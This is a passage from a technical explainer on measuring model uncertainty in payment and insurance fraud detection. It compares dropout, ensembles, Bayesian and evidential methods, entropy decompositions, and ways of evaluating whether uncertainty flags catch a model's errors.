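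Habibpour and colleagues dropped 30% of units and used 1,000 passes, while Salem et al. dropped 25% and used 300. Both also ran dropout passes through every member of an ensemble. An ensemble of 30 networks with 1,000 passes through each requires 30,000 passes per payment.

Fifty dropout passes are usually enough to tell a payment with widely scattered outputs from one with steady outputs. If the outputs vary roughly normally, the relative error in their estimated standard deviation is about 35% with five passes, 10% with 50 and 2% with 1,000. The same is true of ensembles, so five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread, even when their average is a good score.

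The Bayesian justification for dropout is that a network with randomly missing units resembles a draw from an approximate posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this when the dropout rate is not tuned on the training data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on those data. A bank that fixed the rate at 30% would still drop 30% of the units if it trained on ten times as many payments, although the true posterior would have narrowed. They find it more plausible that dropout is an ensemble whose members share weights. In that case, averaging the outputs is useful, but their spread depends partly on the dropout rate the engineer chose.

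Dropout also makes the result random, so the model can flag a payment on one run and not on the next unless the bank fixes in advance which units to drop. This is awkward when a customer asks why the bank blocked a card.

### Variational networks and the Laplace approximation

A variational network learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. In the simplest version, this is a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, so training has to find twice as many numbers. The engineer looks for the combined distribution *q* that minimises

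(number of cases) × (expected training loss under *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ prior)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises straying from the prior. If *q* could take any shape and the loss were log loss, the minimum would be the true posterior. Each training step draws a set of weights, computes the loss and adjusts the means and standard deviations. For each payment, the bank then draws several sets of weights and averages the outputs, as with dropout.

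The simple version ignores correlations between weights and tends to settle around one solution, so it often understates how much plausible networks differ. It can also train slowly. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) ran 500 passes over the training data for Flipout, a variational method, and 100 for ensembles and dropout.

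The Laplace approximation starts from a network that the engineer has already trained in the ordinary way. It measures how sharply the training loss, including the prior's penalty, rises as the weights move away from their final values. Where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights closely. Where it is flat, many values fit equally well. The method then treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights *ŵ*:

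posterior ≈ Normal(*ŵ*, *H*⁻¹)

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at *ŵ*. For the 116,000-weight network, *H* would have about 13.5 billion entries. Engineers therefore simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. That layer has 34 weights in this network, so *H* has only 1,156 entries.

With a last-layer approximation, one pass is enough. It gives the mean *m* and variance *v* of the payment's log-odds, and a standard formula approximates the averaged probability:

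*p̄* ≈ σ(*m* / √(1 + π*v*/8))

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Suppose the trained network gives a payment a score of 0.05. If *v* is 0, the score stays at 0.05. If *v* is 4, it rises to about 0.14, because the plausible values above 0.05 have further to go than those below it. The variance *v* can serve as the epistemic estimate. Its weakness is that it describes only the neighbourhood of one trained network, whereas an ensemble can include solutions that are far apart.

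### Splitting the entropy of a score

Once a method has produced several scores for a payment, the bank has to reduce them to a number it can set a threshold on. The variance split from the opening section is one way. The literature more often uses entropy, which for a fraud probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average score, *H*(*p̄*), and measures total uncertainty.

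To split it, take the divergence of one member's score *p*ₘ from the average:

KL(*p*ₘ ‖ *p̄*) = *p*ₘ log₂(*p*ₘ/*p̄*) + (1 − *p*ₘ) log₂((1 − *p*ₘ)/(1 − *p̄*))

Writing each logarithm of a ratio as a difference gives −*H*(*p*ₘ) plus two terms, −*p*ₘ log₂ *p̄* and −(1 − *p*ₘ) log₂(1 − *p̄*). Averaging over the members turns *p*ₘ in those two terms into *p̄*, and together they become *H*(*p̄*). Rearranging gives

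*H*(*p̄*) = average of *H*(*p*ₘ) + average of KL(*p*ₘ ‖ *p̄*)

The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the bank knew which network was right. The average divergence is the epistemic part. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the network, which is the number of bits the bank would expect to learn about which network is right by finding out whether the payment is fraudulent. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) proves a general version in which log loss gives the entropy split and squared error gives the variance split.

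Two payments with the same average score show what the split adds:

| Members' scores | Average | Predictive entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 0.43 bits | 0.45 bits |

In the second payment, the two low scores each diverge from the average score by 0.29 bits and the high one by 0.77, for a mean divergence of 0.45 bits. The networks all give the other payment the same score, so its uncertainty is all aleatoric. The variance split separates the payments in the same way, but the epistemic share for the second is 60% instead of 51%.

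The aleatoric part is estimated only from the members' scores. If two networks returned exactly 0 and a third exactly 1, the estimate would be zero, even though fraudulent and legitimate payments might still overlap. *JUCAL* warns against treating such a result as proof that there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

### Why high entropy only means a middling score

Predictive entropy is the same for both payments because it depends only on the average score, *p̄*. With two classes, entropy rises as *p̄* goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls symmetrically from 0.5 to 1, so flagging every payment with entropy above some threshold is the same as flagging every payment whose average score lies in a band around 0.5. Setting a threshold on *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) or on "confidence", the larger of *p̄* and 1 − *p̄*, also selects such a band. A bank that already sends mid-range scores to analysts gains no information by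 computing any of these measures.

Habibpour and colleagues flag payments this way, with an entropy threshold of 0.4. Their entropies run up to about 1, which implies they are in bits, so the rule flags every payment with an average score between about 0.08 and 0.92. They describe the ensemble's members as inconsistent in high-entropy cases, but the rule would also flag a payment when the three networks all return 0.3. Low entropy does rule out large disagreement, because the epistemic part can never exceed the total.

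Their ensemble may still be useful, because averaging several networks can produce a better score than any one of them. Flags based on the ensemble's entropy would then be better too, but only because the score is better.

Rebalancing the training data changes the entropy as well as the score. When Salem et al. repeated the fraudulent claims in training, the average dropout score of legitimate claims rose from 0.055 to 0.195. For a claim whose score rose by the same amount from 0.055, entropy would increase from 0.31 to 0.71 bits, however closely the dropout passes agreed.

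The engineer also needs to correct the networks' disagreement for rebalancing. Suppose the networks that returned 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8 had trained on data from which the engineer removed 99 of every 100 legitimate payments. The undersampling formula turns their scores into 0.05%, 0.05% and 3.8%, which average 1.3%. The engineer should correct each score before averaging, because correcting the average score of 0.3 directly would give only 0.4%. Correcting the scores lowers the mutual information from 0.45 to about 0.02 bits, although one network's estimate of the risk is still 73 times the others'.

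Nearly all payments have low fraud probabilities, so their total entropy is too small for the epistemic part, mutual information, to be large. A single threshold on mutual information would therefore mostly pick out payments with fairly high average scores. To find low-scoring payments with unusual disagreement, a bank has to compare them with other payments that have similar scores.

Entropy is more sensitive than variance to disagreement near 0. Networks at 0 and 0.1 have the same variance as networks at 0.45 and 0.55, but the mutual information is 0.052 bits for the first pair and 0.007 for the second. Critics consider this a flaw because they think epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when the scores shift but their spread does not change. They also object that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. Alamri and colleagues give an example in which scores spread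 evenly between 0 and 1 have less mutual information (0.28 bits) than scores divided equally between exactly 0 and exactly 1 (1 bit). For these reasons, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the variance split. For fraud, though, the extra sensitivity near 0 seems useful. A bank may approve a payment if its risk is 0 but not if it is 10%, while a payment at 45% or 55% needs attention either way.

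### Estimates from one pass, and from trees

Evidential networks are designed to learn the uncertainty directly. The network returns two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, which work like counts of evidence for and against fraud. The score is *p̄* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the epistemic variance is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Outputs of 3 and 7 give a score of 0.3 with a variance of 0.019, while 300 and 700 give the same score with a variance of 0.0002.

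This approach is difficult because each training payment has only one recorded outcome, which doesn't show how much evidence the network should report. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), which argues that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, summarises several analyses of the approach. It reports that regularisation, an extra penalty the engineer adds in training, largely determines the estimates, so they are meaningful only relative to each other.

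Distance-aware networks replace the usual last layer, often with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process starts with a distribution over possible functions and updates it to favour those that fit the labelled cases, so its variance is higher for inputs farther from those cases. The layer measures distance between the network's internal representations of payments, not between their original features. Engineers therefore limit how much each earlier layer can stretch or squeeze distances, so that unlike payments stay apart. If the network still gives a new kind of payment a similar representation to a familiar one, the variance stays low.

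Novelty detectors measure how unusual a payment is without changing the fraud model. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary payments, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a payment is unusual. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a case from the rest, with fewer splits indicating a more unusual case. Salem et al. cite a 2023 study of insurance fraud that recommended using isolation forests together with supervised models. These detectors can catch unusual cases that an ensemble misses because all its networks agree, but they also flag harmless ones, such as a customer's first boat purchase, even when the fraud model has scored the payment correctly.

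In a gradient-boosted model, the spread of the trees' outputs does not measure uncertainty, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it rather than predicting the outcome independently. An engineer can instead train several complete boosted models with different random seeds and different samples of rows, then apply the same formulas to their scores. Sampling the rows, known as bagging, helps because training a boosted model twice on the same rows without any randomness produces identical models. CatBoost, a widely used boosting library, also has a "virtual ensemble", which takes less compute and uses shortened versions of one model as its members. These versions share most of their trees, so they tend to differ less than separately trained models.

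### Computing cost and time per payment

Prediction time depends on the size of the network and the number of passes. One pass through the 116,000-weight network takes about 116,000 multiplications. A processor core that performs ten billion multiplications a second would need about 0.06 milliseconds for five such networks, 12 milliseconds for 1,000 dropout passes, and 350 milliseconds for 1,000 passes through each of 30 networks. These figures leave out the time spent fetching data and starting each calculation. Five small networks can fit into a decision that takes a few milliseconds, but 1,000 passes would need several cores or a graphics processor that runs them together.

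| Method | Training | Passes per payment | Use during authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 50 separate networks | one per network | practical with about 5 small networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one network with dropout | about 50 to 1,000 | practical near 50 |
| Variational network | one network with about twice as many numbers, often slow to train | one per draw of the weights | similar to dropout |
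| Last-layer Laplace | one ordinary network, then a curvature calculation | 1 | practical |
| Evidential network | one network with a special loss | 1 | practical |
| Gaussian-process layer | one network with restricted layers | 1 | practical |
| Novelty detector | a second model | 1 for each model | practical if the detector is small |
| Several boosted-tree models | one training run per model | one per model | practical with a few models |

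Time is hardly a constraint when the model scores payments after authorisation. Running 1,000 passes on each of a million daily payments would take one processor core a little over three hours. A bank can also use one network to respond to the shop and run the others afterwards, so that their results are ready for the investigators' queue and the card's next payment. Salem et al. ran all their methods on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, although their main network was far smaller, with about 4,300 weights.

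Running the full ensemble only when one network gives a middling score saves computation, but it can miss payments on which the networks disagree. The payment scored 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8 would have skipped the ensemble if either of the first two networks had screened it.

To score one account, a model that works on a graph of linked accounts, such as the PREF-Gate detector, must also fetch the features of the account's neighbours, and perhaps of their neighbours. This can take longer than the network's own arithmetic, but the bank needs to do it only once per payment and can reuse the features for every ensemble member or dropout pass. Dropout in such a model can also remove random links, so that the spread of scores shows how much a score depends on a few connections.

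### Whether the two parts can be separated

Jiménez and colleagues use artificial data with a known true answer to show how shared errors can distort a deep ensemble's uncertainty estimates. In one region the data contain almost no noise, but the curve is hard to learn. Regularisation kept all the networks too simple there, so they missed the curve in similar ways. The ensemble's estimates were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the true values. A fraud ensemble could make the same mistake on a small fraud scheme. If 20 payments to one shop are mostly fraudulent and thousands of similar payments elsewhere are safe, all the networks may treat the 20 like the rest and agree on a low score.

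Alamri and colleagues found a related effect when they varied network size. Networks with one or two hidden units remained too uncertain even with 20,000 training cases, which would normally suggest noise in the data. The excess uncertainty disappeared in wider networks. A bank that treats a large aleatoric component as proof that nothing more can be learned may therefore give up on cases that a better model could separate.

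Training every member on the same records also leaves out a source of variation. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish the variation that comes from random starting weights from the variation that would appear if the bank had happened to record a different set of frauds. A standard deep ensemble measures only the first. Bagging would capture some of the second, but each network would train on fewer frauds, as already described.

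Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure instead of the epistemic uncertainty it is supposed to measure. Young proves this for two situations. In one, training drives all the networks to the same predictions, so disagreement vanishes although the true uncertainty does not. In the other, the networks fit their training data perfectly, and the variance of their predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance even if the data stay the same.

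The second result is a bigger problem for fixed thresholds than for rankings. The scale multiplies the variance of every case by the same factor, so it doesn't change which payments the networks disagree about most. A bank that sends analysts the 50 payments with the most disagreement would still send the same 50, but one that flags every payment above a fixed variance would need a new threshold whenever it changed its training procedure. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks of mutual information but defends it on similarly practical grounds, citing its success in choosing which cases to label and in detecting misclassified and unfamiliar ones.

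Other critics have found that the two parts barely differ in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested several ways of splitting uncertainty on image data and found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were strongly correlated. De Jong and colleagues give the correlations as at least 0.88 on one set of images and 0.78 on another. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, reports that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates do, even though epistemic estimates are the ones meant to detect them.

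de Jong and colleagues reply that correlation alone proves little. If hard cases are often both noisy and rare, accurate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty will rise together. They propose changing one kind at a time and checking that only the matching estimate moves. To change epistemic uncertainty, they retrained models on between 1% and 100% of the data. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. They did this on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and brain recordings.

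The entropy split worked best with deep ensembles and Flipout, but no method cleanly separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimates of deep ensembles closely followed the amount of data. The aleatoric estimates rose as the data grew, although they should have stayed level. Alamri and colleagues explain that this can happen because networks trained on few cases are overconfident, so their entropy starts too low and increases as more data correct them. This suggests that aleatoric estimates will be too low for rare fraud schemes, where the bank has few examples.

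How a network was trained also affects how closely its epistemic estimate follows aleatoric uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites de Jong and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.985 between the epistemic estimate and true aleatoric uncertainty in a model fine-tuned from a pretrained one, compared with 0.312 in a model trained from scratch. Fraud networks for transaction tables are usually trained from scratch, so the lower figure is probably more relevant, although it comes from images.

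Another response is to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) takes the epistemic estimate from an ensemble's variance and learns the aleatoric one from disagreement among human annotators. The two estimates then picked out different cases. To copy this, a bank would need several analysts to judge the same payments independently. Their disagreement would still only show how hard a payment is to judge for people with the same records, not how often such payments are fraudulent.

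Part of the dispute concerns definitions. Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, then measure it with mutual information. Young proves that this definition and this measure can conflict. In a banking version of the example, all the bank's labelled payments are domestic, and a certain kind of foreign payment is either always fraudulent or never fraudulent, with equal probability. Domestic payments carry no information about which is true. The mutual information for such a foreign payment is 1 bit, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic under this measure. A million more domestic payments wouldn't reduce it, but a single labelled foreign payment would remove it. A bank that blocks every payment of some kind has much the same problem, because it never learns which were genuine.

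In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) conclude that these two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want to describe. Sale and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Alamri and colleagues, defend the distinction, arguing that it still works if researchers state what can change, such as the number of cases, the recorded features or the type of model. This approach suits fraud detection, where labelling more payments, buying location data and training a larger network are separate decisions with separate costs.

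Alamri and colleagues add that none of these measures includes how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities, because those are unknown. A drop in disagreement after retraining is therefore not evidence that a fraud model has improved. The bank has to check the flags against confirmed outcomes.

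## Testing whether the flags find the model's mistakes

A flag is worth an analyst's time if the model's decision on that case would probably have been wrong. A bank can check this on past payments whose outcomes it knows. It applies a cut-off to the scores to determine which payments the model would have approved or blocked, then compares these decisions with what happened. An error is either a fraud the model would have approved or a legitimate payment it would have blocked. The bank then counts how many errors and how many correct decisions the model flagged.

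### The uncertainty confusion matrix

Crossing right or wrong with flagged or unflagged gives four counts, known as the uncertainty confusion matrix:

| | Flagged (uncertain) | Not flagged (certain) |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | true uncertainty (TU) | false certainty (FC) |
| Model right | false uncertainty (FU) | true certainty (TC) |

False certainty does the most damage, because nobody looks at the payment before the bank acts on the error. Four ratios summarise the matrix:

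| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sensitivity | TU / (TU + FC) | What share of the errors did the flags catch? |
| Uncertainty specificity | TC / (TC + FU) | What share of the correct decisions went through without a flag? |
| Uncertainty precision | TU / (TU + FU) | What share of the flags were errors? |
| Uncertainty accuracy | (TU + TC) / all cases | How often did the flag match the truth about the decision? |

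Habibpour and colleagues used the matrix in an early study of card fraud, released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They took 41,326 transactions from Vesta, half of them fraudulent, and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to testing. They compared their 1,000-pass dropout network, their 30-network ensemble and the two combined, flagging every payment whose predictive entropy exceeded 0.4.

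| Method | Errors caught | Correct decisions left unflagged | Flags that were errors | Uncertainty accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 63% | 84% | 33% | 82% |
| Ensemble | 67% | 86% | 32% | 85% |
| Ensemble with dropout | 69% | 86% | 32% | 84% |

These percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts. Let *E* be the number of errors the ensemble made on the 12,398 test payments. It flagged 0.67*E* errors and 0.14(12,398 − *E*) correct decisions, and 32% of its flags were errors:

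0.67*E* / [0.67*E* + 0.14(12,398 − *E*)] = 0.32

The calculation gives about 1,110 errors, give or take 70 because of rounding. The ensemble flagged 744 of them and missed 366. It also flagged 1,580 correct decisions, for a total of 2,324 flags. Errors made up 9% of all test payments and 32% of the flagged ones, so they were 3.6 times as common among flagged payments as in a random sample.

Habibpour and colleagues prefer the ensemble partly for its uncertainty accuracy of 85%. But a system that never flagged anything would have scored 91%, because 91% of the decisions were correct. When errors are rare, uncertainty accuracy has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy.

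The comparison between methods also mixes how many errors each model makes with how well its flags catch them. The same algebra gives about 1,380 errors for dropout, of which about 510 went unflagged. If the dropout flags had caught 67% of the errors, as the ensemble's did, about 455 would still have gone unflagged. More than half of the ensemble's advantage in unflagged errors therefore comes from making fewer errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), which compared methods on image classifiers, asks researchers to account for such effects on the classifier. Sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way for the 67% and 69% figures.

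The entropy threshold flags payments whose average score falls between about 0.08 and 0.92, so the ensemble's disagreement played no separate part in choosing the 2,324 flags. The error rate can also be predicted from the score if it is calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.5, the decision on a payment with fraud probability *p* is wrong with probability *p* below the cut-off and 1 − *p* above it. If calibrated scores were spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.92, 29% of the decisions in that band would be wrong, close to the 32% the ensemble produced. The real scores were probably not spread so evenly, but explaining the ensemble's error rate does not require any information beyond the score.

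### Risk and coverage at every threshold

Raising or lowering the entropy threshold changes the whole matrix. Habibpour and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and higher ones caught fewer errors but wasted fewer flags. A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off at all thresholds together. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

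coverage = unflagged cases / all cases

selective risk = errors among unflagged cases / unflagged cases

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the risk-coverage curve to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and colleagues. To draw it, an engineer sorts the cases from most to least certain and computes the error rate (risk) as the model decides a larger share of them (coverage). The Vesta ensemble's risk is 9.0% at full coverage and 3.6% at 81% coverage. If the flags were random, the curve would be flat at 9.0%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same kind of random baseline for models that identify molecules. Perfect flags would reduce the risk to zero at 91% coverage.

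The size of a bank's review team determines its coverage, the share of transactions the model decides without review. The bank can then read the error rate on those transactions from the risk-coverage curve. A bank that starts with a limit on errors can use the same curve to find the highest coverage that stays within the limit, and from that work out how many analysts it would need.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence, because selective risk divides errors by the number of cases kept, which is small at low coverage. If 1,000 cases are ranked from most to least certain, an error in 10th place counts towards the risk at every coverage from 1% upwards,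 and its total weight is roughly ln(1,000/10), or 4.6. An error in 500th place has a weight of roughly ln(1,000/500), or 0.7, so the more confident error adds almost seven times as much to the area.

Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of unflagged errors by the number of all cases, flagged or not, and call the result generalised risk. This changes the two weights to 0.99 and 0.50. They tested 13 confidence measures on six datasets, and switching to the area under the generalised risk curve changed the ranking of the measures on five of the datasets.

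For card payments, either area includes coverage levels the bank will never use. A team that can review 1% of payments works at 99% coverage, so the curve's shape at 50% doesn't matter to it. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports a separate area for coverage between 90% and 100%, to show what happens when only a few cases can go to review. A card issuer would need an even narrower range, perhaps 98% to 100%. Areas from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers normalise them differently, as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out.

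Selective risk also counts every error equally, so it can rank flags that find no missed fraud above flags that find many. In the running example of a million payments with 2,000 frauds, a model with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% misses 400 frauds and raises 998 false alarms. Suppose it blocks every payment that raises an alarm, and analysts can check 10,000 payments. If the flags catch 300 of the missed frauds and no false alarms, the selective risk is 0.111%. If they catch 700 false alarms and none of the missed frauds, it is only 0.071%. Deng avoids this problem by measuring the share of frauds among approved payments and the share of legitimate payments among blocked ones, with a separate limit for each.

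### Oversampling and the claim of self-awareness

Salem et al. applied the same matrix to their 15,420 car insurance claims, 923 of them (6%) fraudulent. They again used dropout, an ensemble and the two combined, and split the claims randomly while keeping the fraud rate the same in both parts. They trained each method on the original claims, on data with repeated frauds, and on data with artificial frauds from SMOTE. They report that resampling increased uncertainty by 65% to 299%, and that the increase was strongly correlated with misclassification. They take this as a sign of "improved self-awareness of prediction reliability".

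Their own results suggest a simpler explanation. They give the average score for fraudulent and for legitimate claims. Weighting the two by their shares of the data gives the fraud rate each model predicts overall, which should be about 6%:

| Training data | Dropout | Ensemble | Ensemble with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Repeated frauds | 21% | 12% | 25% |
| SMOTE | 17% | 13% | 21% |

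The models trained on the original claims predict the right amount of fraud. Those trained on resampled claims predict two to four times too much, as expected when scores are not corrected for the changed class balance. The inflated scores also raise the entropy of the predictions.

The 65% and 299% match increases in the standard deviation of scores across claims and do not measure uncertainty about individual claims. The standard deviation rose from 0.129 to 0.213 for the ensemble on fraudulent claims and from 0.069 to 0.275 for the combined method on legitimate ones. Oversampling alone can produce such increases without giving the model any new information about a claim. If engineers repeat the frauds until the classes are equal in size, the odds of fraud rise about 16-fold. Two claims that scored 0.02 and 0.10 then score about 0.24 and 0.64, which makes the gap between them five times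 larger.

Resampling may still have helped a little. Salem et al. stress that the gap between the average scores of fraudulent and legitimate claims widened, but the scores within each class also became more spread out. Measured in standard deviations, the gap stayed at 0.9 for the ensemble when they repeated the frauds and fell to 0.8 with SMOTE. For the combined method, the gap rose from 1.0 to 1.3 with SMOTE, which suggests that it ranked claims better.

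Salem et al. also plotted uncertainty against score for correct and incorrect decisions. The two groups overlapped on the original data and separated after resampling. The cut-off may explain the difference. They used the test claims to choose each cut-off, taking the score at which accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were closest together. On the original data, where the average fraudulent claim scored only about 0.14, that score must be far below 0.5.

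Suppose the balanced cut-off was 0.08. A claim with a score of 0.10 then counts as fraud, and if the score is calibrated, this decision is wrong 90% of the time. Its entropy is only 0.47 bits, while a claim at 0.5 has the maximum of 1 bit even though that decision is wrong only half the time. The spread of dropout outputs has a similar bias, because scores near 0 have little room to vary. Resampling raises the scores and moves the balanced cut-off towards 0.5, so the decisions with high uncertainty begin to be the ones that are often wrong.

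A better baseline is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted, which is 0.10 for the first claim and 0.5 for the second. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) uses this definition and notes that, with two classes, this probability is the larger of the two only when the cut-off is 0.5. Fraud teams often use much lower cut-offs, so the difference matters to them.

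Salem et al. illustrate their claim with one fraudulent case. The original dropout model gave it an average score of 0.05 (standard deviation 0.05), the model trained on repeated frauds gave it 0.27 (0.34), and the SMOTE model gave it 0.75 (0.18). They interpret this as a move from confident error to justified doubt to a confident correct answer. But resampling also raised the scores of legitimate claims, and one fraudulent case can't show how many of those claims ended up above the cut-off. Salem et al. call for a formal calibration analysis of the uncertainty estimates.

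### Base rates, later data and the score alone

Neither study shows how well the flags would work at the fraud rate of card payments. Suppose the Vesta ensemble's flags still caught 67% of errors and left 86% of correct decisions unflagged in the running example, where the model makes 1,398 errors in a million payments. The flags would catch 937 errors but also cover 139,804 correct decisions, so analysts would have 140,741 payments to review. Fewer than 1% of the flagged payments would be errors, compared with 32% in the balanced test. A bank would raise the threshold, and the share of errors caught would fall by an amount that cannot be predicted from a balanced test.

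The scores would also need correcting because the model was trained on balanced data. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a score of 0.92 means a fraud probability of only about 2%, yet Habibpour and colleagues' rule would treat any payment scoring above 0.92 as certain fraud.

Both studies also split their data at random, so they do not test performance on later cases. With a random split, payments from one stolen card or one fraud campaign can appear in both training and test data, which makes the test too easy. Vu (2026) compared random and time-ordered splits on the two-day ULB data and found a lower area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) with the time-ordered split. PR-AUC measures how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate payments.

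The most important omission in both studies is a comparison with the calibrated score of a single network. Without it, neither study can show that 30 networks or 300 dropout passes find errors that a plain score band would miss. According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), none of the insurance study's three reviewers requested a calibrated baseline or a test on later claims, though one wanted a more detailed breakdown of what each component contributed.

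### What studies with a simpler baseline found

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found that, in image classification, none of the prevalent methods outperformed the class probability of an ordinary network across a range of realistic sources of failure. The result dates from 2022 and does not involve transaction tables, but it is a good reason to require that uncertainty methods for fraud detection be compared with this baseline.

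Flags based on the score alone can be useful in fraud detection. *FAA Framework* ranked about 500,000 test transactions by how close their scores were to the cut-off and sent the nearest 1,500, or 0.3%, to a language model for investigation. Replacing the detector's decisions with the investigator's raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by almost 9% on two datasets. To improve on this, an uncertainty method would have to pick 1,500 transactions whose investigation raises F1 by more.

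Deng also set the bands from the score alone and tested them on payments in chronological order, with simulated audits. If fraud risk had not drifted since the audits, the model could have decided 84.4% of payments automatically on IEEE-CIS and 67.4% on the ULB data. Analysts would have reviewed 24.1% and 46.0% of payments, including audits, which is far more than most card issuers could manage.

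*Semi-Supervised Bayesian GANs with Log-Signatures for Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Hirnschall, 2025) compares a Bayesian model with an ordinary network of nearly the same design. The Bayesian model averages over sampled weights and also learns from unlabelled and artificial payment histories. The data came from BankSim, a simulator based on a Spanish bank's records. They had a fraud rate of 1.2% and were split randomly. With 29 labelled frauds for training, the Bayesian model had a PR-AUC of 0.620, against 0.588 for the ordinary network. With 288, the ordinary network was slightly ahead, at 0.772 against 0.767.

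These figures measure the quality of the score, not of any flags, and the early advantage may come from the unlabelled data rather than the Bayesian averaging. Still, for a bank with thousands of labelled frauds, the more elaborate model may not rank payments better. Which model did better in the study also depended on the measure. A random forest matched or beat the Bayesian model's PR-AUC at every training size, but when the budget allowed action on only 0.5% of transactions, the Bayesian model's expected cost was 35% to 45% lower.

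*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), from Mastercard, is the closest test of whether anything finds a fraud model's errors better than the model's own score. It uses two datasets. The first has more than three million card transactions a month, with 0.42% fraud among those the issuer approved. The second covers card accounts, with 0.91% fraud. The researchers trained a boosted-tree fraud model on two months of data, then trained a neural network on the third month to predict which of the fraud model's decisions would be wrong. They tested the network on the following six months against two rules that use only the fraud model's score.

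| Data | Rule for flagging | Flags that were errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions | larger class probability below 0.7 | 43% | 37% |
| | entropy above 0.8 | 51% | 48% |
| | learned error predictor | 66% | 64% |
| Card accounts | larger class probability below 0.7 | 42% | 41% |
| | entropy above 0.8 | 45% | 49% |
| | learned error predictor | 68% | 65% |

For every 1,000 errors on the card data, the learned predictor raised about 970 flags and the entropy rule about 940, so the predictor's lead does not come from flagging far more cases. The lead is good evidence that a transaction's features can reveal likely errors that a band around 0.5 misses, and it holds at a low fraud rate and on later data.

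The score-based results are harder to interpret. The probability rule flags scores from 0.30 to 0.70, and the entropy rule, measured in bits, flags scores from about 0.24 to 0.76, so the entropy band contains the probability band. On the card data, the wider band would have added about 80 flags and 110 caught errors for every 1,000 errors. Each flag can catch at most one error, so these figures are possible only if rounding hides the difference and nearly every added flag was an error. Either the two rules did not use the same scores in the way the description implies, or errors were concentrated at the edges of the band.

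Errors could cluster away from 0.5 because Sethi and colleagues trained the fraud model with a weighted penalty, which tends to inflate scores. The error predictor also learned from a month of labels that the score-based rules did not use. A fairer baseline would use that month to recalibrate the score and then flag the decisions least likely to be right, which might remove part of the predictor's lead. The study did not test ensembles or dropout, so it does not show whether disagreement between networks carries the extra information.

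### A test a fraud team can run

A team can find out whether disagreement, or any other uncertainty estimate, earns its place by holding everything else fixed.

1. The team splits its payments by date. It might train on six months, use the next two to calibrate scores and set thresholds, and test on the three after that. The calibration and test months keep their natural fraud rate and must be old enough for disputes to have arrived.

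2. It chooses one predictor, such as the calibrated average of five networks, applies the bank's cut-off and freezes the decisions. Every flagging rule then faces the same errors. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* follows this design, keeping the average score as the predictor and varying only the uncertainty measure.

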